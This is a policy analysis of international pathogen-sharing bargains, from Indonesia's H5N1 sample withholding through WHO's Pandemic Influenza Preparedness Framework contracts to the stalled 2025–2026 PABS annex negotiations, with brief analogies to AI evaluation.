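Other states could have punished Indonesia for withholding. Irwin reports that Laurie Garrett and David Fidler raised the possibility of taking the matter to the UN Security Council. She considered this unlikely, partly because the council had passed only six resolutions on health in its history and partly because China, a permanent member, disliked the idea of using disease as a reason to interfere in a state's affairs. Donors did not cut Indonesia off either. Its share of the American and Japanese vaccine grants came about four months into the refusal.

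Raveché cites a professor at the Indonesian Academy of Sciences who said the academy had considered keeping its data private and earning royalties on any products, but had given in to international pressure. The health ministry held out for much longer.

### Where the formula falls short

An equal split is a reasonable default when both parties can wait equally long, but if one is more patient, it should get more. If the supplier receives a share b of the total gain, then x = b(1 − s)V − (1 − b)c. For the hard-to-replace supplier in the table, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the concession from 40 to 20. It is hard to say who was more patient over H5N1. Rich states feared that a pandemic might start at any time, which should have made them eager to settle, yet they let the talks run for four years.

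Domestic politics can turn c into a benefit. If Supari gained more in popularity from standing up to the West than the refusal cost her, c was negative for her personally and the formula gives a larger concession. But a minister who gains from a quarrel may not want to end it. Once her political gain exceeds (1 − s)V, the other side won't offer enough to satisfy her. Supari's remark that deadlock was better than compromise fits this well.

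The formula also covers only one bargain at a time, but the parties had to consider later ones. After the Singapore talks in 2007, Fidler cited a report that many people feared a system in which governments would work out what they could gain from a new disease before helping to contain it. A state with that fear has a reason to resist even a small concession, because it may have to make the same one for every other pathogen.

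Threats also have to be believable. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett argues that a threat to punish another country deters it only if the punishment is both severe and credible. A punishment is credible if the countries imposing it are better off carrying it out than backing down, and severe punishments tend to be less credible because they also hurt those countries. Indonesia had passed the simplest test of credibility by actually stopping its shipments, but it is much less clear that it could have kept this up in a crisis. If H5N1 had begun spreading between people in Java, Indonesia would have needed immediate help from foreign laboratories and vaccine makers, so the refusal would have been hardest to maintain just when the samples were most valuable. Its repeated promises to resume sharing caused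 a different problem, because the other side also had to believe that a concession would bring the samples back.

Finally, Indonesia was dealing with several parties that had different roles and interests. WHO wanted the viruses, governments wanted protection, and companies made the vaccines. In March 2007 WHO offered to buy vaccine for poorer countries if manufacturers set some aside, as Irwin describes. As that condition shows, WHO's power was limited because it could negotiate over vaccine but had none of its own to supply.

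### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

The formula takes s as given. One country's refusal could matter so much because of how countries' efforts combine. Disease surveillance is largely a public good, because a warning about a new virus benefits countries that did not pay for it, and one country's use of the warning leaves no less for the others.

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two alternatives. The amount of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. The amount of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution, so one success is enough for everybody. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, since nobody can rely on others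 to make up for a missing link. They tend to undersupply best-shot goods more, since everyone can hope that somebody else will succeed.

Barrett uses disease eradication as an example of a weakest-link good, since a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. His example of a best-shot good is the knowledge of how to make polio vaccine. Researchers in the United States developed both main polio vaccines with money from a private American foundation, and countries everywhere now use them.

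*COVID-19 Activities* (2023) classes the tracking of outbreaks as a weakest-link activity, which is roughly right for pandemic flu. The network still has some value when Indonesia sends no samples, because laboratories can learn about an outbreak in Vietnam from Vietnamese ones. But nobody knows where the next pandemic will start, and if it starts in the one country that outsiders cannot observe, good monitoring everywhere else cannot make up for the lost time. In 2003, for example, the Chinese authorities kept a SARS outbreak secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. Indonesia was a particularly important link because it had about half of the world's recent human cases of H5N1.

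In a weakest-link arrangement, each member has something like a veto, regardless of its wealth. This helps explain how a middle-income country could hold up a system run mostly from rich ones. But a country that uses this veto also harms itself, because it loses protection along with the others.

The usual remedy for a weak link is to help it. *COVID-19 Activities* argues that rich countries may have to fund a poorer country's efforts or supply them directly, although each rich country would prefer that another did so. American, Australian and Japanese donors had put more than $10 million into an Indonesian programme that enlisted farmers to track bird flu. Indonesia needed the help, because it had about 30 million backyard farms and even a fully cooperative government would have missed many infections. Such aid works when a country is unable to contribute, but it achieves much less when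 the country is able to and refuses, particularly when its minister objects to depending on charity.

The knowledge of how to make a vaccine is a best-shot public good, but the doses are not public goods, since a dose given in Sydney is not available in Jakarta. Indonesia was contributing to a public good and asking for doses, or at least a right to them, in return. It is much less obvious whether AI evaluation has a similar weakest-link structure, and the leverage of excluded states depends heavily on the answer.

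### Did the refusal produce the 2011 agreement?

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework followed Indonesia's withholding of its viruses, but at least three other factors may also have contributed to it: earlier worries about vaccine access, the experience of the 2009 pandemic, and diplomacy by a wider group of states.

Experts had been warning about access well before the dispute. Fidler cites a 2003 article on the global vaccine supply and a 2006 WHO action plan to increase it. Raveché credits the Indonesian stalemate with prompting the action plan, but this cannot be right if the plan dates from 2006, when Indonesia was still sending samples for vaccine work. WHO was already trying to increase vaccine production, but it had not connected the supply of viruses with a claim on the vaccine. Fidler argues that Indonesia's use of the samples changed the politics of the issue, and that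 the 2007 resolution established withholding as a useful way to make WHO and industrialised countries deal with neglected problems.

The H1N1 pandemic then showed the access problem in practice. On 7 July 2009, WHO's advisory group on immunisation noted with great concern that a few industrialised countries would have most of the world's vaccine for the next 12 months because they had signed purchase agreements (see *The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE) on Immunization*). In September, President Obama offered other countries up to 10% of the American supply through WHO, and other governments also donated vaccine and money. *New Complexities and Approaches to Global Health Diplomacy*, which gives the State Department's view, treats the American offer as a diplomatic success. But for countries without contracts, donors still decided how much to give and when, which was what Supari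 had objected to. The pandemic turned out to be fairly mild, so the shortage did less harm than it could have.

According to Irwin, negotiators had already agreed on most of the draft framework they sent to the World Health Assembly in May 2009, two months before the advisory group's warning. H1N1 therefore cannot have created the framework's basic design. The remaining disputes were over the parts most likely to cost money.

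H1N1 did not lead quickly to a deal either. In May 2010, Fidler (2010) wrote in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* that the prospects for a new global framework were poor, because the existing arrangements served most developed states better. His forecast proved wrong when negotiators reached an agreement less than a year later, but his reasoning is still a caution against assuming that the pandemic had changed rich states' interests.

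The pandemic may have helped mainly by strengthening the argument for permanent rules. *Can Foreign Policy Make a Difference to Health?* says the pandemic exposed the limits of improvised arrangements, and reports that a diplomatic group of seven countries, including Indonesia, was ready to work on something more lasting. Rich states' alternative to an agreement was also getting worse. By 2010 many countries were negotiating bilateral contracts for virus transfers, and some wanted to bring pathogens under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Separate national deals would probably have been slower and less predictable for vaccine makers than one standard contract.

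Support from other developing countries mattered throughout. They backed Indonesia in meetings but kept sending their own samples. Irwin suggests they had no need to stop, since Indonesia had already put the issue on the agenda. By the formula, their samples weakened Indonesia's position by keeping s above zero, but their diplomatic support strengthened it, because the Assembly usually decides by consensus and a country with so many sympathisers was harder to isolate. That support also made a general agreement more likely than a private settlement with Jakarta.

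Indonesia's refusal to share viruses is therefore the best explanation for why serious negotiations began in 2007 and why they tied viruses to benefits. It is a weaker explanation for why they succeeded in 2011, because by then H1N1, the threat of a patchwork and four years of coalition diplomacy had also had time to affect the outcome. The refusal alone seems unlikely to have been enough, but it is quite possible that without it there would have been more vaccine factories and donations and no contract.

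### Conditions for leverage

A state that hopes to win something by withholding an input is in a strong position to the extent that these conditions hold:

1. The other side would lose a great deal without the input, and knows it.
2. The other side cannot replace the input from other suppliers, from stocks it already has or with a different technology.
3. The need recurs, so that one delivery does not use up the leverage.
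4. The supplier can bear the cost of withholding, including any retaliation, for longer than the other side can bear to go without.
5. Other suppliers join the refusal, or could not fill the gap if they tried.
6. The other side believes both that the refusal will last and that a concession will end it.
7. Whoever needs the input can deliver the concession, or can get somebody else to deliver it.
8. There is a forum in which the parties can turn a one-off concession into a lasting rule.

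## How the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework exchanges viruses for benefits

Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework), countries send WHO's laboratories any flu virus that could start a pandemic. Companies and institutes outside this laboratory network must sign contracts with WHO to receive the viruses, and manufacturers must promise benefits in return. Flu companies that use the network also pay WHO a yearly sum. Indonesia had wanted to decide on each commercial use of its viruses, but it gave up that right in exchange for standard terms covering every country's viruses.

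### What states agree to share

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) describes governments' duties in mild terms. Governments "should" provide material from all cases of H5N1 and similar viruses, promptly and "as feasible". The sending country chooses which of WHO's specialist laboratories receives it. The country's own laboratories should try to send live virus, which was missing from the three samples that reached Tokyo in 2007. A country may also supply a company directly, provided that WHO's laboratories get the same material as a priority, so a deal like the one Indonesia discussed with Baxter is still possible.

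The Framework covers patients' specimens, viruses grown from them, the candidate vaccine viruses that WHO's laboratories prepare, and genetic material extracted from the viruses. Laboratories can exchange all of these for diagnosis, surveillance and other non-commercial public health work without following the full procedure.

When a state hands over a sample, it agrees in advance that anyone who accepts the standard contracts may receive and use the sample. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement for vaccine makers, because they never have to negotiate with the country where a virus appeared.

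States can at least see where their viruses go, which Indonesia could not do in 2006. A public online database records each movement of the material into, within and out of the network, although WHO's director-general may relax this recording requirement for a pandemic strain during an emergency.

### From a resolution to binding contracts

The World Health Assembly adopted the Framework under Article 23 of WHO's constitution, which allows it to make recommendations. A state that ignores the Framework therefore breaks no treaty. The binding obligations come from contracts that laboratories and companies accept for their own reasons:

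1. A laboratory that wants WHO's recognition as a member of the network, GISRS, must accept WHO's terms of reference. By doing so it also accepts Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1), the contract for transfers inside the network. It need not sign anything further.
2. Under SMTA1, the laboratory consents to transfers outside the network only if the recipient has concluded a second contract, SMTA2, with WHO.
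3. A company that wants the virus therefore has to sign an SMTA2, which commits it to providing benefits. If it later quarrels with WHO and they cannot settle the matter themselves, the dispute goes to binding arbitration.

Laboratories want WHO's recognition and companies want the virus, so both will sign without a treaty that compels them. But a company that can get what it needs outside the network has no reason to accept the terms.

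SMTA1 addresses the scientific grievances that Indonesia raised in 2006 and involves no vaccines or money. A laboratory that receives a virus must actively seek the participation of scientists from the country of origin, involve them in preparing papers and acknowledge their contribution. Neither the sending nor the receiving laboratory "should" seek patents on the material itself. The penalties are mild. The director-general can recommend a way to settle a dispute and, after a serious breach, may suspend or revoke a laboratory's WHO status.

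### What outside users promise under the SMTA2

WHO sorts recipients into categories A, B and C, and each category has its own menu.

| Recipient | Minimum commitment | Options |
|---|---|---|
| A: makers of vaccines or antivirals | Two options | Donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine production to WHO; reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices; donate antiviral treatments; reserve antiviral treatments at affordable prices; license technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms; license it free of royalties |
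| B: makers of other pandemic products, such as test kits | One option | Donate test kits; reserve test kits at affordable prices; help strengthen laboratories and surveillance in developing countries; help transfer technology to them; choose either of the licensing options in A |
| C: universities, research institutes and other recipients | None | Consider a contribution, such as training |

The 10% figures are a starting point for negotiation, and a footnote allows 5% to 20%. The percentages apply to "real time" production, so WHO should receive its share as the doses leave the factory. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) accordingly describes the SMTA2 as an advance supply contract.

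The menu gives companies a lot of choice. A vaccine maker could satisfy it without donating any doses, by reserving 5% of its output at an "affordable" price, a word the Framework does not define, and licensing some technology for a royalty. Actual contracts seem to exceed this minimum. Knowledge Ecology International (2023), an organisation that works on access to medicines, noted that vaccine makers' contracts generally combine donated and reserved doses.

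The model contract also leaves WHO and each company to negotiate many terms, including liability, duration, termination and force majeure (the events that excuse a party from performing).

Other promises were never written into contracts. States "should urge" manufacturers to charge poorer countries less and to set aside part of each production run for them. WHO's director-general was to build a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million for containing the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic began. The stockpile depended on manufacturers' donations, and if they gave too few doses, WHO and its members would "explore" other ways to fund it.

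### The Partnership Contribution

The SMTA2 mostly concerns a future pandemic, whereas the Partnership Contribution brings in money every year. Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests pay it to WHO if they use GISRS. Member states set the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, and WHO rounds this to $28 million. Under the framework, the payment was supposed to change with those costs, but WHO still bases it on the 2010 figure, so inflation has been reducing its value.

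According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, WHO determines who should pay by sending a yearly questionnaire to existing contributors, to companies and institutions that do influenza research and development, and to everyone listed in the tracking database as a recipient of the viruses. Each manufacturer's amount depends on its "nature and capacities". Working out a formula took longer than the negotiators had planned. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO plan for pandemic flu proceeds with questions* (2013) reported that payments began on the basis of market share before WHO and the companies had agreed on a method. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, said the industry had wanted to start paying and settle the method later.

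WHO's options against a company that refused to pay are less clear. The 2011 text says manufacturers "will make" the contribution, but WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023), the plan for spending the money from 2024 to 2030, calls the payments voluntary. The model SMTA2 does not mention them. According to Health Policy Watch, WHO said in 2017 that some payments had come late.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total collected at $350 million. If that figure runs to the end of 2025, it falls short of the $392 million that 14 full payments would have produced, so companies have probably paid late or too little in some years. Even so, they have paid most of what WHO expected over more than a decade without a flu pandemic, which is more than one might expect from payments called "voluntary".

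WHO keeps 10% of each year's money for the secretariat that runs the Framework, including the staff who negotiate SMTA2s. It divides the rest 70–30 between preparing for a pandemic and responding to one. For a full payment of $28 million, the sums are:

- $2.8 million for the secretariat;
- $17.6 million for preparedness;
- $7.6 million for the response fund.

WHO also deducts an administrative charge as it spends the money. When the Executive Board discussed the 70–30 split, China and Nigeria supported it, while the United States asked what the money would buy and how WHO would consult those affected, according to notes by the People's Health Movement. WHO has kept the split since, and as of 2023 it had spent none of the response fund. On these proportions, the fund's share of the $350 million is about $95 million before interest, enough to cover some early costs of a pandemic while WHO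 waits for donations.

The preparedness money has supported 86 countries. Splitting one year's $17.6 million evenly among them would give each about $205,000, minus a share of what goes to regional and global projects. The money pays for laboratories, training, pandemic plans, studies of how much illness flu causes, and support for medicine regulators. South Sudan began reporting laboratory data to WHO's global flu database and drafted its first national pandemic plan. Iran started writing a plan with WHO's support in 2019 and revised it using lessons from COVID-19. WHO's own mid-term review found that some countries had adapted flu systems built with this money to fight COVID-19.

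None of this rewards a country for the particular viruses it sends, so a richer country that sends many dangerous ones may get nothing. WHO chooses countries by need, capacity and commitment, and reminds them that it expects them to share viruses. The Framework gives priority to developing countries, particularly those with H5N1 cases, so a country in Indonesia's position would have a strong claim. A poor country that has never sent a dangerous virus can also benefit.

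### What WHO has secured so far

WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of other products and 76 with academic and research institutions. The 76 institutions did not have to offer anything, but 29 did, mostly training. For example, WHO and the University of Siena held a workshop on laboratory quality and safety, with participants from 12 countries, including Indonesia.

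The manufacturers' total has probably grown since WHO compiled that list. It signed eight new agreements in 2025, for a total of 19 with makers of pandemic products, according to WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026), and its anniversary page counts more than 100 SMTA2s of all kinds. The promised supplies for the next flu pandemic are:

- more than 900 million vaccine doses, or about 11% of future production;
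- up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment;
- 250,000 diagnostic kits.

The number of doses WHO would receive is uncertain because the vaccine contracts promise percentages of production. The figure of 900 million doses, at 11%, assumes that manufacturers will make about 8 billion. If they made half as many, WHO would get about half as many. If each person needed two doses, 900 million would protect about 450 million people, far fewer than live in the countries that could not buy their own. Still, WHO would have a contractual claim from the first batch, whereas in 2009 poorer countries had to wait for donations.

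### Promises that no pandemic has tested

There has been no influenza pandemic since the Framework began, and COVID-19 did not trigger the contracts because they cover only influenza. No manufacturer has therefore had to hand over a share of its pandemic vaccine while other customers were demanding the same doses. The promises of antivirals and test kits are also untested, as is the response fund.

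The most trouble could come from a manufacturer's home government, which is not a party to the SMTA2 and might forbid exports until its own population had enough vaccine. Whether an export ban would excuse the company depends on the force majeure clause it negotiated with WHO. Arbitration would help little, since a ruling a year later could not replace doses needed in the first months.

Delivery is a problem even when companies are willing. WHO's plan for 2024–2030 includes developing "operational frameworks" for carrying out the SMTA2s, so in 2023 WHO was still working out how to turn the contracts into deliveries. WHO also reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years to check that they would work in a pandemic.

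Rourke (2019) raised the more basic objection in *The Milbank Quarterly* that the transfer agreements create no direct contract between the state that supplies a virus and the company that uses it. SMTA1 secures viruses for WHO and SMTA2 for companies, but Rourke concluded that SMTA2 might not bring the supplying states any tangible benefit.

WHO answers that the SMTA2 is legally binding and gives it predictable access to supplies, which it can pass on to countries without them. The two positions are compatible. WHO has a claim on the company, but Indonesia, for example, would have no contract of its own to enforce and would depend on WHO to press the claim and allocate the doses. One organisation negotiating for everyone probably gets better terms than most small states could get alone, but a country that shared its virus has no guaranteed priority when doses are allocated.

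WHO also acknowledges in its spending plan that preparing the world for a flu pandemic would cost far more than the companies pay.

### Using a virus without receiving it

The Framework's obligations depend on physical material. But a company can download a virus's genetic sequence, the order of the chemical units in its genes, from a database. If the company makes a vaccine from the sequence alone, it has received no material from GISRS and does not have to sign an SMTA2.

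Negotiators knew about this problem in 2011. They agreed that laboratories should share sequences quickly, noted the trend toward public databases, and asked the director-general to consult the Framework's advisory group about how to discuss the remaining issues. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development*, a 2016 expert review recommended adding sequence data to the definition of the covered materials. At the 2019 Assembly, Indonesia and Thailand wanted sequences treated the same as samples. The United States insisted that the contracts did not cover benefits from sequence data, and the Assembly left the question open.

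WHO's own analysis supported much of the critics' case. It listed sequence data among the issues that members had to address urgently to keep the Framework relevant, and cited several flu products that companies had already developed from sequences alone. But it added that manufacturers still needed physical viruses to test their products. As long as that is true, a company may be able to start developing a product without the network but will need the network to finish it.

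In the bargaining formula, sequences increase s, the share of the samples' value that the other side can get elsewhere. The Framework may be adding to this problem, because some of the Partnership Contribution funds better genomic sequencing in GISRS laboratories. Better sequencing helps detect outbreaks, but it also produces more data that companies can use without a contract. The Contribution itself is less exposed to the problem than the SMTA2, because manufacturers owe it each year for "using" GISRS, which could include relying on the network's analyses as well as its viruses.

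Another gap let companies use the physical viruses indirectly. A university could obtain a virus, sign an SMTA2 that required no benefits, and then do work on it for a vaccine maker. The vaccine maker never received the virus, so it owed no benefits. WHO identified the gap in a 2018 analysis, and the advisory group warned member states about it the following January. After five rounds of consultations led by Australia and South Africa, the Assembly closed the gap in May 2019.

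A manufacturer must now sign its own SMTA2 if a laboratory has formally agreed to use the material on the manufacturer's behalf, whether for sale, public use or regulatory approval. WHO declined to say whether any company had used the loophole. The new wording still requires a contract or "formal agreement", so it may not cover a company that only learns from a laboratory's published results.

### The exclusion of seasonal flu

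Because negotiators left seasonal flu out of the Framework, the most regular commercial use of countries' viruses creates no duty to sign an SMTA2. WHO has considered including seasonal flu, but some countries and outside experts feared that this could overload GISRS. The network already handles seasonal viruses, so the extra burden would presumably come from the tracking and contracts. That burden could be heavy, since more than 12 million samples pass through GISRS each year.

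Leaving seasonal flu out has also caused problems for manufacturers. Seasonal viruses can fall under national laws based on the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on access to genetic resources and sharing their benefits. In 2019 the drug industry's international federation told the Assembly that some countries had delayed or stopped sending seasonal samples because of such laws, and the Assembly asked WHO to examine specific cases. Companies avoided the Framework's obligations for their main product but also lacked its standard permission to use the viruses. The Framework also excludes pathogens other than influenza. WHO's members have extended their talks on a system for those pathogens to May 2027 at the latest.

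### What the supplying states gained, and what they did not

Developing countries now have a claim, through WHO, on products that they previously had to buy or wait for others to donate. They have also received money and training, and their scientists have a better chance of credit for work on their viruses. Laboratories in the country where a virus originated can request candidate vaccine viruses and get them at the same time as laboratories elsewhere. A country with its own vaccine factory could use these to start production without waiting for a foreign company.

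They also gained a voice in running the system. An advisory group of 18 experts, drawn from three member states in each of WHO's six regions, monitors the Framework and advises the director-general on how to spend the Partnership Contribution. In choosing members, WHO must balance developed and developing countries and take account of those affected by the viruses. This gives poorer countries more influence than they had in 2007, but the members serve as independent experts, not as government representatives. The group can only advise, while the director-general decides how to spend the money and the World Health Assembly oversees the Framework.

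Neither the group nor a supplying state controls how a company develops a vaccine. The company decides whether to make one, how to design it and how to run the trials, and SMTA2 does not stop it from patenting the result. If it picks the donation and reservation options, it owes WHO a share of the doses but no say in its development decisions. On the ladder of inclusion in AI testing, this arrangement is closer to using a restricted model than to testing one before release.

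Approval likewise stays with each country's regulator. The Framework urges states with strong regulators to help others build theirs, and some of the companies' money funds this work. The head of Egypt's drug authority credits WHO's support under the Framework with helping the agency become the first in Africa to reach WHO's third level of maturity for regulating both vaccines and medicines. A country with such an agency can judge a vaccine for itself, but it has no vote on whether the manufacturer's home country approves it.

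## Why a wider pathogen-sharing bargain has stalled

In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to extend the exchange of viruses for benefits from influenza to other pathogens that could start a pandemic. They left the rules of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (the PABS annex). By November 2026 they had held nine rounds of talks on the annex without reaching agreement.

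### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) puts the rapid sharing of pathogen samples and genetic sequences "on an equal footing" with the sharing of benefits. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests, "targeting 20%" of its production in real time. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the manufacturer's nature and capacity. Countries receive these products according to risk and need, whether or not they supplied the pathogen.

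This is firmer than the influenza menu, which does not require donated doses. But the 20% applies only to "participating" manufacturers, so a company that signs no contract with WHO owes nothing. It also applies only in a pandemic emergency. For a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's lower level of alarm, the agreement provides only "options" for access and leaves the annex to define them. The Africa Group had wanted manufacturers to donate at least 20% of production in these emergencies too, and at one point proposed 15%, according to Third World Network, a campaign group that supports the developing countries' side.

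*Negotiating Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)* explains that states cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex, and that at least 60 states must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect. Article 12 also requires all parts of the exchange to start at the same time, so rich states cannot get the samples first and settle the benefits later. Developing countries can therefore hold up the whole treaty by refusing a weak annex. But they also want much of what the treaty contains, including its provisions on technology transfer and supply, so a long delay has drawbacks for them too.

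### A missed deadline and a one-year extension

The Assembly gave negotiators until May 2026. Developing countries began unusually united. At the fourth round, in December 2025, the Africa Group and the Group for Equity made a joint statement on behalf of 80 countries (South Centre, *SouthNews No. 544*, 2025). The Group for Equity is a cross-regional bloc of 33 countries, including Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. That month the two groups and their allies also proposed draft standard contracts for anyone receiving samples or sequences.

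They wanted the contracts in the annex itself, so that every user would face the same terms. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and WHO would then negotiate with each manufacturer, much as it does for influenza. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that the EU and other industrialised countries objected to applying full contracts to every user from the earliest stages of research, whether or not a product followed. They feared this would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to get pathogens outside the system.

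Negotiators missed the deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. It also extended the mandate to "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which the developing countries wanted. The extended mandate makes purely voluntary benefits harder to defend, but it does not settle what the contracts should contain or who has to sign them before getting access.

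In the September round, countries still disagreed about when sharing and benefits should begin. Many countries, especially developed ones, wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen and then share it on request. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in a remote animal population might not yet threaten anyone. Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a regional epidemic, but would not promise products at that stage. One delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that countries could not accept a duty to share without contracts and early benefits (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The complaint is reasonable, because a country would have to hand over a pathogen within days but might wait decades for a pandemic emergency that entitled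 it to anything.

In November the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and negotiators scheduled further rounds for January, February and March (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states repeated their commitment to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

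### The federated and hybrid models

Since July 2026 the talks have centred on two designs, a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" model from the EU. Both would send samples through a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and give each sample a permanent identifier that also stays attached to its sequence. They differ mainly in who controls the sequence and when a company must promise benefits.

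Suppose that a laboratory in Senegal finds a new virus. Under the Africa Group's plan, *The Federated Model* (2026), the process would run as follows:

1. Senegal sends a sample to a reference laboratory, possibly abroad. The recipient accepts a transfer agreement before the sample leaves.
2. The reference laboratory sequences the virus. The sequence goes to a "sovereign node", a database that Senegal runs or chooses, and WHO keeps only an index of what each node holds.
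3. A researcher who wants to study the sequence registers once and accepts a data access agreement. A manufacturer must also sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.
4. The user sends an analysis to the node, which runs it and returns only the results. Nobody downloads the raw sequence, even in an emergency.

The contract would require manufacturers to donate 10% of production and sell WHO another 10% at cost, a stricter term than "affordable". A company that broke the rules could lose its credential. To address concerns about speed, the plan cites a European genomics project that runs similar queries across 22 countries and puts the typical response time at 5 to 30 minutes.

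The EU's plan, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), would let Senegal choose a green, orange or red option. Under green, a user accepts a transfer agreement or online terms of use but need not promise any benefits. Under orange, the user commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later. Under red, the user signs the contract before getting access. Sequences would go to WHO-recognised databases, some of which do not require users to register. Senegal could also bypass the system and make its own deal with a company or laboratory.

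| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples | WHO-coordinated laboratories, under a transfer agreement | The same laboratories, and others outside the system if the provider wishes |
| Who holds sequences | A database that the provider runs or chooses | WHO-recognised databases, some of them open |
| When a manufacturer must promise benefits | Before access | Before access, later or never, depending on the provider's choice |
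| What is traceable | Every query, result and transfer, linked to a registered user | Origin and transfers, but not the identity of users in databases without registration |

One advantage of the hybrid model is that it resembles what scientists already do. Alexandra Finch, who works on a project for a global public health convention, noted that researchers in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks had used several platforms, from the unrestricted GenBank to GISAID, which requires registration. She thought a hybrid could attract more participants, but only with enforceable benefit-sharing obligations (Cullinan 2026, in *Pandemic Talks*).

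Its weak point is the choice it gives providers. If one country insists on a red light and its neighbour offers the same virus on green, a company will go to the neighbour. Countries would be under pressure to compete by offering easier terms, which standard contracts are supposed to prevent. The orange light has a similar problem. *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026), also from Third World Network, notes that the plan sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign.

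The federated model deals with this by giving every host the same rules. But its promise that no copy of a sequence will circulate seems too strong. Users are allowed to take away results such as alignments, which compare sequences letter by letter and usually display them, so a determined user could probably reconstruct much of the sequence data. The promise also depends on sequences entering only recognised databases. If a traveller carried the Senegalese virus to the United States, which is outside the talks, a laboratory there could sequence it and publish the sequence.

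It is also unclear how firm the ban on downloads is. The plan allows no exceptions, but Shashikant and Ramakrishnan report that the system would block downloads unless the providing country had permitted them. Scientists would find this softer version easier to accept, but a single permitted download could undo the protection for that sequence.

### The argument for enforcing at the point of sale

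Both models assume that companies will promise benefits in order to get pathogens. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International thinks this gives providers unreliable leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a note for the September round, Love (2026) pointed out that the duty to share with WHO is not exclusive and that many countries have already agreed to share pathogens elsewhere. A virus that spreads widely is also easy to find. Companies had little trouble getting samples during COVID-19, so a system of this kind would have given them little reason to sign.

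Love adds that conditions on access can harm research. Scientists learn more from a sequence when they can combine it with clinical records, protein structures and wastewater data, and a duty to track each sequence makes the data harder to combine.

Artificial intelligence makes tracking harder still. A model that designs vaccines may have been trained on millions of sequences, all blended into shared parameters. Love argues that nobody could then prove that one country's sequence led to a particular product. A company could truthfully say it did not know whose virus it had used.

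Love proposes instead that governments require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product in their territory to sign a contract with WHO. The requirement would apply even if the company had used nothing from the PABS system, but it would cover only the product's use against the pathogen in question, so a company could keep selling an existing antiviral for another disease as before.

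Love wants governments to withhold something with a lower s, which in the bargaining formula is the share of its value that the other side can get elsewhere. A company refused a sample in Dakar may find the same virus in Lagos or in a database, but it has no substitute for the German market. The rule would also apply to American companies that sell in countries that join the agreement, although the United States has stayed out.

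The plan is difficult to enforce because large markets mostly belong to states that are not short of vaccine. Senegal could refuse to register a product, but the manufacturer would lose few sales and Senegalese patients might lose a treatment. The plan therefore needs the EU, Japan or large middle-income countries such as India and Brazil to enforce it. Even they might hesitate to turn away a vaccine during a pandemic because its maker had no contract with WHO. The threat of refusal would probably work best before a pandemic, when companies could sign to avoid any risk of delay. Love accepts that governments could ignore the rule in a crisis but thinks the same is true of any PABS system. Love attributes the opposition to countries that do not want to enforce the rule or doubt that others would.

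### The case for contracts at the point of access

When the November round opened, Pakistan responded to the argument that manufacturers can get sequences anyway. It said "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules, and that countries would share quickly once they could see what they would get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

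Pakistan's argument has some merit. A company about to invest heavily in a vaccine has reason to prefer a virus with clear legal status to one that a foreign government might later claim. The company may also need the physical virus for testing, as influenza manufacturers do. But the argument is weaker in an emergency, when a company may start with whatever genetic sequence it can find and settle the legal questions later.

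Supporters of early contracts such as Shashikant and Ramakrishnan also argue that anonymous databases would leave WHO to track down thousands of users afterwards, many of whom could deny having used a sequence. This is a good reason to require registration, and scientists use GISAID widely even though they have to register. It is a weaker reason to make every user sign a full benefit-sharing contract, since most researchers will never make a product.

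The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026) goes further by arguing that a hybrid would breach Article 12 itself. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, wants contracts to bind everyone in the chain. It also wants to delay countries' duty to share pathogens until a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. That would protect providers from handing over pathogens in exchange for promises from companies that never sign, but manufacturers could then prevent the system from starting by not joining.

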